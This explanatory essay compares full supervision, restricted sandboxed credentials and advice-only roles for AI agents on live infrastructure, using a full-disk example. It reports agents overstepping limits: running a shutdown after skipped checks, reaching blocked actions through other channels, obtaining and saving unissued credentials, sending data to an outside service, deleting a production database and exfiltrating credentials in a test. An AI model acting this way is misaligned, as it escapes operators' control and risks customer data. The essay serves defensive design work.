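# Access for AI agents on production systems: full supervision, sandboxed credentials or advice only

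## How an AI agent acts on a live system, and three ways to limit it

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with faults such as a server that stops responding, a bad software release or a full database. Some now give part of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools. Google and Microsoft both run such agents on live infrastructure, where an agent that can run commands can cause an outage or end one in minutes.

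Operators limit the risk in three main ways. Under full supervision, a senior engineer approves each action before it runs, or watches it run and can stop it. With sandboxed credentials, the agent acts unattended, but its logins work only for a limited set of resources and operations. In an advice-only role, the agent reads the system and recommends changes, but a person makes every change, with recovery plans in place for mistakes.

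### Production, staging and credentials

A production system is the set of live servers, databases and networks that real users depend on. Most companies also keep a staging system, a copy with test data where engineers try changes first. A wrong command in staging may take an afternoon to fix, but in production it affects customers at once. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large services running. It warns that an agent's speed and scale can make a failure spread further and faster than a human operator's would. The paper gives this as a reason for care but does not measure the effect.

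A staging command and a production command often differ only in the address they are sent to and the credential they use. A credential is a token, key or role that proves to a system who is calling and what the caller may do. In Microsoft's description of its Azure SRE Agent, the `az` tool needs a token for the Azure cloud, `git` needs access to a code repository, and `kubectl`, which controls clusters of servers, needs its own credential. Credentials range from read access to a single log file to full control of a company's account. Under the rule of least privilege, each identity gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Google applies this rule by not letting agents run on their developers' standing credentials, because one errant prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide.

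### A full disk at 3 a.m.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a monitoring system raises an alert: the disk under an online shop's order database is 95% full. The disk holds 1,000 gigabytes, 50 remain, and the database uses another 10 every hour. At about 8 a.m. the database will have nowhere to write and the shop will stop taking orders. An agent receives the alert and considers four actions:

- read the logs, to find out what is filling the disk;
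- delete old log files;
- enlarge the disk by 200 gigabytes;
- delete another storage volume, which looks unused, and give its space to the database.

None of these is foolish on its face, and an engineer woken at that hour might consider the same four.

### From text to a command

A language model produces only text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions. Microsoft says the harness runs the agent's loop, enforces policy, registers the tools and fetches the credentials.

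The harness gives the model the alert and a list of tools, with what each one does. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to use (resize disk, volume "orders-db", 1,200 gigabytes). The harness reads that text, obtains a credential and sends a request to the cloud provider, whose software checks the credential and changes the disk. The harness returns the reply to the model as text, and the model writes its next call. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times in one incident. Google is standardising on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification that lets an agent discover and call tools. Google's tools for production range from searching logs to shifting traffic between sites.

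The provider's software receives only a valid request, without the reasoning behind it, so it cannot distinguish a good idea from an invented fact or an instruction that an attacker planted in a log line. Any limit on the agent therefore has to act between the model's text and the change on the server, or provide a way to reverse the change.

### The five steps of an action

It helps to break a single action into five steps: propose, authorise, execute, check and undo.

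In the "propose" step, the agent picks an action. Google's operations agent submits its choice to a separate control program instead of running it directly. That program fills in the missing details and turns the request into a concrete plan.

At the "authorise" step, a person or a program decides whether the plan may run. Google's control program performs a dry run, which predicts the outcome without changing anything. It also confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for other actions already under way. If the risk looks high, it sends the request to an engineer. Other gates are simpler. *Human in the Loop*, documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a gate that runs a tool call at once if the call is on an allowed list or already trusted. Any other call waits for a person to approve or cancel it. Temporal, whose software runs long-lived workflows,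 publishes an example agent that can wait days for an answer and cancels the action if a time limit runs out first.

An agent with a valid credential can still take the wrong action. Microsoft had instructed its agent to shut down and release virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a past case where the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Microsoft calls this "Right authority, wrong action", and adds that the command took a path its approval policy never intercepted.

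In the "execute" step, somebody's credential is used to make the change. In the "check" step that follows, Google's agent waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and starts a new investigation if it does not.

"Undo" is the least developed of the five. Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress and blocks new ones, but it does not restore what an agent has already deleted. Some research systems can also reverse an agent's actions. One is STRATUS, described in *POLAR* (2026), which runs each repair as a bounded transaction with a saved checkpoint, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and has a separate undo agent to reverse them. It keeps or reverts a repair based on a score of how severe the incident is. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found some form of rollback in only 27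 of 435 works. That count includes reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Only the last would help with a deleted volume, and the survey found it rarer still.

### Where each arrangement puts its limit

| Step | Full supervision | Sandboxed credentials | Advice-only role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Agent | Agent | Agent |
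| Authorise | Senior engineer | Fixed permissions | Engineer |
| Execute | Agent | Agent | Engineer |
| Check | Agent and engineer | Agent and monitoring | Engineer |
| Undo | Engineer or agent | Engineer or agent | Engineer, from a prepared recovery plan |

Under full supervision, the agent at the shop wakes an engineer and asks to enlarge the disk. She reads the request and approves it at 3:20 in the morning, and the agent makes the change. The agent's credential also allows it to delete the volume that looks unused, so if it asks to do that instead, only her judgement at that hour protects the data.

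With sandboxed credentials, the agent can act without waking the engineer. The company has given it a role that can read logs, delete files in one directory and enlarge this one disk up to a ceiling. The agent enlarges the disk at 3:01 and the engineer finds a note in the morning. If the agent tried to delete the volume, it would get an error, because the role doesn't have that permission. But nobody reviews the actions the role does allow. Databases need their transaction logs to recover from a crash, and if those logs are in the same directory as the ordinary log files the agent is allowed to delete, it can delete them too.

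The advice-only agent reads the logs, works out that a reporting job is filling the disk, and recommends enlarging the disk. The engineer still has to wake up, and she types the command herself. This resembles full supervision, except that the agent holds no credential that can change anything, so a flaw in the approval software cannot let an action through. She can still follow bad advice, and the company relies on its backups if she does.

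Real deployments mix these approaches. Microsoft's current production rule is: "Reads stay autonomous, writes wait for approval, deletes are blocked." At the shop, the agent could read the logs freely but would need approval to enlarge the disk, and it couldn't delete the log files or the volume. Microsoft considers the rule safe but crude, because it treats every change alike. The rule forbids a deletion that could ruin the company, but it also forbids clearing a directory of stale debug output, which may well be the quickest sound fix.

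### Reversibility, blast radius and recovery

An agent's action is reversible if a further action can restore the earlier state exactly, and irreversible if nothing can restore it with reasonable expense or effort. Many actions fall between the two. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four classes. Some change nothing, like reading a file, and some are reversible, like setting a flag. Others are compensable, like sending a mistaken email, which can be corrected but not unsent. The rest are irreversible, and the paper's examples include deleting unique data without a backup.

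Reading logs changes nothing. Enlarging the disk is compensable rather than reversible, because cloud providers commonly let a disk grow but not shrink. Going back means copying the data to a smaller disk, which takes some work and adds to the bill. Deleting old log files is irreversible unless a copy exists, though often nobody would miss them. Deleting the volume is also irreversible unless the company has a recent backup, which makes it compensable. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model cannot change these classes and that only different tools can, such as tools with an undo operation or workflows that put off the irreversible step. This follows more or less directly from their definitions, though a better model might still choose the wrong action less often.

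Blast radius is the set of systems, data and users that one wrong action can harm. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, turn it into a number for their experimental repair system. They take every service within three links of the one the agent wants to touch and give each a weight between 0 and 1 according to its traffic. They then multiply that weight by the share of a simulated minute during which the action slows the service or raises its error rate, and add up the results:

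B = Σ (traffic weight × share of time degraded)

Suppose enlarging the shop's disk needs a short restart. Checkout (weight 0.8) is disrupted for a quarter of the minute, and order history (weight 0.3) for half of it. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35.

They combine this with a score r for how easily each type of action can be undone, which they calibrated on 30 hand-labelled recoveries. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.90 and restarting a service scores 0.10. Their "rollback confidence" is 1 − (B/B_max)(1 − r), where B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the same incident. At half the maximum blast radius, a configuration rollback has a rollback confidence of 0.95 and a restart has 0.55. With the default threshold of 0.6, the rollback runs unattended and the restart goes to a person.

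The formula is useful mainly because it makes an operator consider reach and reversibility separately. But it measures degraded service, weighted by traffic, and a disk volume that looks unused has no traffic. Deleting that volume would score close to zero even if it held the only copy of last year's invoices. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving deletion out of the five types of action their system can take.

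Operators use two other measures for lost data. The recovery point is how much recent data a restore loses, and the recovery time is how long the restore takes. Suppose the "unused" volume holds 480 gigabytes of live customer records, the last backup ran at 11 p.m., and the agent deletes the volume at 3 a.m. A restore brings back the records as they stood at 11 p.m., so the company loses four hours of changes. If the backup system copies 4 gigabytes a minute, the restore takes two hours. Backups every 15 minutes would cut the loss to at most 15 minutes of changes, but the restore would still take two hours. Both figures assume that somebody notices the deletion while the backup still exists.

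### The older scales of automation

Engineers argued about how much to leave to a machine long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to.

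The middle levels are the relevant ones here. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in how much the person hears about it afterwards.

An advice-only agent sits at level 4 and an approval gate at level 5. An engineer who watches the agent and can stop it is nearer to level 6. People tend to call the last two "a human in the loop", but they differ when the engineer sleeps through the alert. At level 5, the agent doesn't act without her approval, so the disk keeps filling towards 8 a.m. At level 6, the agent acts unless she stops it, which is welcome if it has proposed a bigger disk but possibly ruinous if it has proposed deleting the volume.

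Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale of automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. This describes an advice-only agent much better than one number does, because the agent may do nearly all of the gathering and analysis but none of the acting. They also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which applies to an engineer whose night work changes from diagnosing faults to judging an agent's diagnoses.

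Sandboxed credentials fit these scales badly because the agent works at level 7 or above inside its boundary and can do nothing outside it. The 1978 ladder ranks systems by how much say the person keeps, but it doesn't measure how much an action can affect or whether anyone can reverse it. An agent at level 5 with an administrator's key can delete a whole database after one careless approval, which an agent at level 10 cannot do if its only credential gives read access to logs.

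Recent scales for AI agents mostly use the same axis as older ones. Google has its own scale for operations work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build in-house, adopts the same five roles and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank. The agent contacts the approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a permission, while the observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. For the approver role, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

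## The case for a senior engineer on every action

Supporters of full supervision want a senior engineer to decide whether an agent should take each action its credentials allow, because she knows things about the company that nobody has written down. At the shop, she may remember that the finance team opens a certain storage volume only once a quarter, or that a promotion starts at 6 a.m. and orders will triple. The agent has only the logs, documents and tools connected to it.

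Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that some instructions are ambiguous because they leave out facts about the user and her situation, and a more capable model cannot supply facts it never received. Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem, they say, because text that an attacker plants to mislead the agent can mislead the checker too. A person who approves an action states her intent directly, so nobody has to infer it. Of the 21 production agent systems they surveyed as of April 2026, fifteen ask a person to approve actions as the agent works, and none relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe.

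The survey is weaker support for human approval than those who cite it believe. A vendor may add an approval button because customers expect one, and counting these buttons doesn't show how many bad actions they stop. The systems they name as typical are mostly coding assistants, where the person who approves an action is the one who set the task. When an alert sets the task at 3 a.m., the engineer on call has to infer what the company wants, much as the agent does, though she usually knows far more about the service. So the argument that the approver has more context applies to production work better than the argument that the approver knows what was intended.

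Supporters also care about who is accountable for the result. If an engineer approved a deletion, the company knows who judged it sound and can ask her why. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an operations agent that needs an operator's approval for every change. AWS's *What's new* says the audit log will link each approval and action to that operator. But if an engineer had only 40 seconds to review a vague request, the record of her approval is mostly useful for assigning blame.

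The usual objection is that approving every action takes too much human effort. Microsoft complains that if every meaningful action needs approval, the human is "still operating the system one click at a time". This slightly understates the agent's contribution, since it has already diagnosed the problem by the time the engineer clicks. Wang and colleagues accept that current approval prompts wear people out, but they want to improve the prompts rather than reduce human oversight. They cite the precedent of browser security warnings, which most users ignored until researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

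### Prior approval and live watching

"Supervision" can mean prior approval, where nothing runs until a person agrees, or live watching, where the agent acts without waiting and the person can only interrupt. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

An engineer watching an agent has to see each command, understand it and stop the agent before the damage is complete. A cloud provider can accept a request to delete a volume within seconds, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't bring the data back. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in half an hour, the engineer has about six seconds to check each one.

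The available controls also don't always act at once. AWS lets an engineer send a message to an investigation while it runs, but the agent picks up messages between its reasoning steps, according to AWS's *Document history*, so a correction typed during a step waits until that step finishes. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines has built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. That could halt an agent stuck in a loop, but it probably wouldn't stop a single deletion. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake", according to TechRadar's *In an era of times of great change* (2026). His argument holds for deletions, although AWS was about to launch a competing kind of control.

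Watching works when harm builds up slowly, as when an agent moves traffic between sites over ten minutes or restarts servers one at a time. An engineer who sees errors rise after the first restart can stop the agent before it restarts the other servers. When an action finishes in one call, she can stop it only if the agent needs her approval first.

### Inside an approval gate

At an approval gate, the agent submits a command or a plan, and the software holds it until an engineer responds. *ApprovalAction*, an AWS programming reference page, lists separate identifiers for the held tool call, the approval request and resuming the work. The engineer's answer, APPROVED or REJECTED, goes back with these identifiers, which tie it to one call, so approving a bigger disk doesn't release something else the agent has waiting.

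Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google requires a dry-run mode in every system its agents may act on, partly so that human reviewers can see the outcome and blast radius beforehand. Engineers already work this way with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. In one setup guide, AWS tells engineers to run `terraform plan`, review the list of changes carefully, and then run `terraform apply --auto-approve`. But unless the engineer saves the plan to a file and applies that file, Terraform works out the changes again at the second command. If something changed in between, it may apply a change the engineer never saw.

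A dry run can show that a command will delete 480 gigabytes of data, but not whether anyone needs that data.

The reviewer then sees the request, which should include the target, the predicted effect and the evidence. The sample in Microsoft's *Run modes* lists the application, the proposed restart, the reason (high memory use) and the expected downtime of 30 to 60 seconds. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions*, documentation for a commercial incident-response agent, adds a risk level and a note on reversal, in this case that an engineer can unsilence the alert at any time. Google has its agents log the signals they used, the explanations they considered and their confidence, so a reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

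The engineer can approve a single action or a broader set of actions. AWS gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples of button text. A broader approval reduces interruptions, but it also covers actions she hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" buttons silently widen what a system trusts, and they found only two systems that offer any way to narrow it again.

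Finally, the software makes the change and records who approved it. Google gives each agent an identity separate from any person's and keeps an unalterable record of its actions. Without separate identities, an investigator could not tell an engineer's own command from one that an agent ran under her login.

### Approving a command, a plan or an effect

Approval per command is the easiest form of supervision to build. The engineer sees exactly what will run, but she reviews each command in isolation. Ten restarts may each look harmless but together take the service down. Wang and colleagues estimate that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, and engineers review less carefully as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. A gate that blocks particular commands can also miss another route to the same result. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was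 still reachable through a different channel, and has since closed that gap.

When the engineer approves a plan, she can judge the steps together. A mitigation plan from AWS includes the actions, a way to confirm that they worked and a way to revert them. But an agent may replan between any two calls, and Microsoft warns that if people approve only the plan, "everything after it runs unchecked". The system can also change after approval. If a plan to clear old files is approved at 3:05, another job may have started to use those files by 3:20. In December 2026 AWS documented a middle option, in which an operator runs a plan one stage at a time and can stop or roll back along the way.

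Approval per effect requires approval for each change to the live system, whichever tool the agent used. This prevents the agent from avoiding review by switching tools, provided the check recognises every kind of effect. Microsoft now treats the operation, its target and its evidence as one unit. The same command can shut down a disposable test machine or a critical server, and either shutdown can be wrong if the evidence is stale or invented. Approval per effect still doesn't catch individually harmless changes that add up to harm, so Google's control program also enforces rate limits.

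Microsoft wants an independent program to score each action, so that only risky or poorly supported ones reach a person. It calls this the least settled part of its design. Strict supporters of supervision would say this approach abandons their position, because a program then determines which actions a person never sees.

### Two-person approval and the role of seniority

Long before agents, software companies had a similar rule that engineers don't approve their own changes to production. The engineer describes the change, how she tested it and how to undo it, and a colleague reviews it before it goes live. For code, this usually happens in a pull request, a set of edits proposed for the main copy. The colleague may catch a mistake that the author has stopped noticing. The rule also prevents one careless or malicious person, or a thief with one stolen login, from changing production alone.

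Agents can use the same process. In a walkthrough from AWS, a coding agent turns a proposed fix into edits and opens a pull request. A developer reviews it, and the merge starts the deployment. But this puts only one person on each change, where the old rule required two. If the developer who asked for the fix also approves it, no independent person has reviewed it. To keep the original protection, a company would need an approver who didn't request the work, and perhaps a second one for dangerous changes. Google similarly isolates the agent that writes code from the one that writes its tests or reviews it.

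During an outage, many companies let an on-call engineer skip the usual second approval and have a colleague review the change afterwards. If an engineer checks an agent's proposal at 3 a.m., the change may get more scrutiny than it otherwise would.

Companies ask for a senior reviewer because much of the job is noticing what a request leaves out, which is easier for someone who has seen the system fail before. The reviewer also needs the standing to refuse when a manager wants the site back up immediately. Bacancy, a software consultancy, advises customers of Microsoft's agent to treat its unattended output as a junior engineer's work that a senior engineer signs off, though this is a rule of thumb with no measurements to support it.

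Software can check an approver's role more easily than their experience. In Microsoft's product, only people with the agent's administrator role can approve actions, and an administrator may know little about the database in question. Over the longer term, Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers to move from handling incidents to designing guardrails, and they call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially. If they are right, the next generation of approvers will have repaired fewer outages themselves, so their seniority will be less useful for judging an agent's actions.

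### How current products ask for approval

AWS's Ops Agent, then called DevOps Agent, gained the power to change customers' systems on 25 August 2026, with that power switched off by default. Takayama (2026) tested it three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The standard role excludes little beyond identity and account management, but the agent never works with the whole role. After each approval, AWS issues temporary credentials for only the approved operation and resources, provided the operation is on AWS's own list. The agent refuses some requests even with approval, such as deleting resources, which AWS wants operators to do with their own credentials.

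Takayama created two faults in a demonstration system. In one, a missing firewall rule cut the application off from its database. The agent proposed the right repair, but the software blocked it because it wasn't on the list of permitted operations. In the other, a network route was missing. After Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route and the application recovered. The controls worked as designed both times, but two staged faults can't show how well engineers judge real requests.

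In Microsoft's Review mode, the agent asks before it makes a change, but the approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds separate controls, the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval. In October 2025, Microsoft told customers that by default the agent never made changes to Azure resources without explicit human approval. In its current documentation, the agent's general setting still defaults to Review, but each incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, which overrides the general setting. The same page recommends Review for production incidents, so an operator who wants that has to select it.

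Several vendors treat approval as a trial period. Microsoft suggests keeping its agent in Review for two to four weeks, then giving it autonomy for the patterns that engineers consistently approve. Google's agent needs approval for critical operations but already handles minor incidents alone, and Google describes the approval stage partly as a temporary way to build trust. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that Garman complained in December 2026 that many companies still approve agents' actions one by one, which he thinks limits the agents' usefulness. Resolve AI is stricter than these vendors. Its agent only proposes actions, and each one needs explicit approval.

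A supporter of full supervision could accept the probation period for restarts and still reject it for everything else, because a month of sound restarts is poor evidence that the first request to delete something will also be sound.

### The volume deletion as an approval request

At 3 a.m. the shop's agent wants to delete the storage volume that looks unused. AWS's agent would decline, but suppose the shop's gate allows deletions with approval. A poor request might read:

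> Disk usage on orders-db is critical (95%). Proposed action: delete unused volume data-07 to free 480 GB. Approve or deny?

The request names a target, a reason and an action, much as Microsoft's sample does. But it presents "unused" as a fact when that is the agent's guess, and it omits whether the deletion is reversible and how long the engineer has to decide. An engineer woken by a full-disk alarm could easily mistake the deletion for routine cleanup.

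A good request would give her something to disagree with:

> - **Target:** volume data-07, 480 GB, production account, no owner listed
> - **Effect, from dry run:** permanently deletes all data on the volume
> - **Evidence that it is unused:** no reads or writes in the past 30 minutes
> - **Evidence against:** 3 GB changed since the 11 p.m. backup
> - **Not checked:** which application uses it (inventory service unavailable)
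> - **Undo:** restore the 11 p.m. backup in about two hours; later changes are lost
> - **Time left:** orders-db fills at about 8 a.m.
> - **Alternative:** enlarge the orders-db disk by 200 GB, which adds about 20 hours
> - **Options:** approve this deletion once, or deny

The engineer can deny the deletion request in under a minute. Something has written 3 gigabytes to the volume since 11 p.m., so it is in use, and a bigger disk solves the immediate problem. The failed inventory check alone should be enough to stop the deletion. Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after a similar gap in its checks.

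If the agent fills in the whole request, the mistake that led it to propose the deletion may also affect which evidence it selects. A separate control program should take the backup time, recent writes and dry-run result directly from the cloud provider's records, and the agent should supply only its reasoning. Even then, a request to delete a volume that the finance team opens once a quarter would look sound, because the volume would have no recent writes and, if the backup system still kept it, a complete backup from months ago. Whether the data survived would depend on the engineer remembering what the volume was for.

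## The case for restricted credentials and a sandbox

If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete a volume, nobody has to remember what the volume was for in the middle of the night to prevent a mistaken deletion. The agent may still conclude that the volume is unused, but its request to delete it fails.

Supporters of this arrangement distinguish between instructions and permissions. An operator can write "never delete a volume" into the agent's prompt, and the agent will usually comply. But the model reads that sentence along with the alert, the logs and anything an attacker has planted in them, and nothing forces it to obey. Wang and colleagues point out that the plain-language rules in products such as Claude Code and Cursor depend on the model's compliance, which they think is worth no more than a promise. A permission limits what the agent can do even when the model ignores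 its instructions. Of the 21 production systems they surveyed, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted directories or network addresses, and 15 ask for approval as the agent works.

The limit also has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change it. Microsoft sums up its approach as "The environment is the policy." If the software that checks commands runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent may be able to edit it or switch it off.

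According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the risk of deploying an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards make failure less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Its engineers have therefore put most of their effort into limiting the damage a failure could do.

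One of Anthropic's internal tests supports this choice. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, malicious instructions that looked like a colleague's request. In 25 attempts, the agent sent stored cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft. The test repeated a single trick, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work.

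### Least privilege, from 1975 to agents

The main idea dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the list in *Principles*, written for a university course on computer security. Three of the eight principles apply directly to agents.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". This reason applies whether or not the agent is malicious, so an operator can apply the rule without first deciding how far to trust the agent.

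Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses every action that nobody has explicitly permitted. If an operator leaves a needed action off the list of permitted actions, the agent gets an error, and somebody notices and corrects the list. If the operator instead kept a list of forbidden actions and forgot one, the agent would get access, and perhaps nobody would notice until it had done some harm.

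Complete mediation means checking every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A token that works for an hour has a similar weakness, because it usually stays valid after the task that justified it has ended.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A backup job runs the same few operations every night, so an engineer can list them. An incident agent faces a different problem each time, and Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance all the permissions it will need. Operators are then tempted to grant too many. Wang and colleagues cite an agent at Replit, a coding platform, that deleted a production database in July 2025 because its sandbox allowed writes to production during a development task. Microsoft's answer is to issue authority for each task and let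 it expire when the task ends.

### An identity and a credential for the agent

An operator can restrict an agent separately only if the agent has its own account. If it uses an engineer's login, it can do everything she can, and revoking its access also revokes hers. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that separate identities let Google reserve some actions for people.

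According to Microsoft's product documentation, each Azure SRE Agent has its own identity, with access only to the groups of cloud resources that the customer selects. The agent also gained its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, at the Ignite 2026 conference, according to the company's product news page *azure sre agent*. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, each session gets a token with reduced permissions that can be revoked without affecting the user's own token.

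In Microsoft's product, the user can approve an action that the agent's own identity lacks permission for. The action then runs with the user's credentials, which Microsoft doesn't keep afterwards. This is convenient, but the action is limited only by the user's permissions, and safety again depends on a person reading a prompt.

A shared agent creates a different problem, because someone with few permissions might ask it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Microsoft therefore has the caller's role determine which tools, memory and credentials are available before the agent starts reasoning, so the agent can never extend the caller's authority. People with the reader role can observe the agent but can't direct it, and operators can manage shared settings but can't approve high-privilege actions.

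Credentials can also be short-lived. Microsoft's ordinary identity tokens last about an hour, and its action tokens work for a single tool call. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it does little to prevent mistakes, because an agent can delete a volume with one call. To prevent those, the operator has to limit which operations the credential allows and on which resources.

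### A separate machine for the agent's code

Agents often write small programs as they work, such as a script that counts the errors in a log. Microsoft first ran this code on the same machine as the harness, the software around the model. The company had copied the design from coding assistants, which usually have a person watching.

During an early test, the agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived token for the code repository expired. The harness was supposed to supply any new credential. Instead, the agent worked out from the harness's code how to log in again, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use. The agent was finishing its task, with no attacker involved, and it ended up with access its operators hadn't issued.

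Microsoft says that better checks inside the harness wouldn't have solved this, because code on the same machine can interfere with them. It therefore keeps the agent's reasoning in a trusted environment and runs the agent's code and tools in a micro virtual machine, a small simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel. Microsoft chose this over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the host machine's kernel. The agent can freely inspect files and start programs inside its virtual machine, but it can't reach the software that sets policy or issues credentials. Each tool call starts a new process that ends with the call, so one call can't read another's settings.

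Anthropic reached a similar split in a different way. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so none of it worked if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the reasoning outside and kept the code execution inside. Cowork can also let the agent read and write files in a mounted folder but not delete them, which is roughly what the shop wants for its disks.

### Outgoing traffic denied by default

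An isolated machine with an open internet connection can still leak data. In another of Microsoft's early failures, an alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there. The prompt had told the agent not to do this, but the network didn't block the request. This was only a test image, but the same behaviour could have sent a customer's data to an unvetted company.

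Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only approved destinations. The agent can still try to send the image, but the connection fails.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections. A compromised agent can send out any sensitive files it can read unless its network connections are limited. If only the network is limited, the agent can break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

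A stolen credential can still be used when the agent is limited to a list of approved destinations. The shop's agent needs to reach the cloud provider and the code repository, which are also where a thief would use its credentials. An approved destination may also offer more functions than the operator expected.

### A proxy that adds the real credential

The agent's tools have to log in to other systems, but any credential inside the virtual machine is available to all the code running there. Microsoft's solution is to let the agent use a credential without holding it. The process works roughly like this:

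1. A tool in the sandbox asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string of characters that has no value elsewhere.
2. The tool sends its request with the handle through a proxy, a separate program that all outgoing traffic must pass through.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, matches the destination and the operation, and hasn't been used before.
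4. The proxy swaps the handle for a short-lived real credential and forwards the request.
5. The handle stops working once the request is complete.

A handle for pushing changes to one branch of one repository doesn't work for a different repository. Copying the handle gains nothing. Existing tools don't need rewriting because they still ask for credentials in the normal way. The design also addresses the repository failure, because the proxy side now issues and renews credentials outside the agent's machine.

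Anthropic uses a similar design for Claude Code on the web. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is sending, including whether it is pushing to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token.

Microsoft's product documentation explains token handling less clearly than its engineering account does. According to one passage, tool code never handles tokens directly, but according to another, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs inside the sandbox. Customers who depend on this protection should ask Microsoft which description applies to their version.

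### Secrets in the data, and authorised mistakes

The proxy protects the credentials that tools use to log in, but an agent can also come across secrets in the data it reads. During one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its report and also stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Extra copies therefore ended up in places that nobody checks when replacing old credentials.

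Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The pilot is only internal, and the filter can remove only the secrets it detects.

In the fourth failure, the agent shut down a virtual machine after running only three of its five safety checks. None of these layers would have prevented this, because the agent already had the authority to shut the machine down. Microsoft intends to address this with the independent program that scores each action, which it is still building.

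Such a program makes a judgement, so it can be wrong in ways a fixed permission can't. A comparable classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code lets through about 17% of the actions where the agent goes further than it should. An operator could instead make the permission depend on the checks. The proxy would issue a credential for the shutdown only after all five checks had passed, so a failed logging service would block the action. This works when engineers can list the necessary checks in advance, as Microsoft's engineers did.

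Microsoft's account is good evidence that ordinary agents, with no attacker involved, find routes their designers didn't expect. It omits how many runs produced the four failures and how often the new layers have blocked anything since. Microsoft is also describing its own product, although it is fairly open about what remains unfinished.

### A policy for the shop's disk

For the full disk at the shop, the agent's permissions could look like this, in simplified notation rather than any provider's actual syntax:

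```
identity:  disk-agent (no person uses this account)
expires:   1 hour after the alert

allow   read metrics and logs    on orders-db
allow   enlarge volume           on orders-db, up to 1,400 GB
allow   extend file system       on orders-db
deny    delete volume            on every volume

refuse everything else
```

The last line already covers deletion, but the "deny" line is there in case somebody later gives the agent a broader role. In AWS's permission system, for example, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere.

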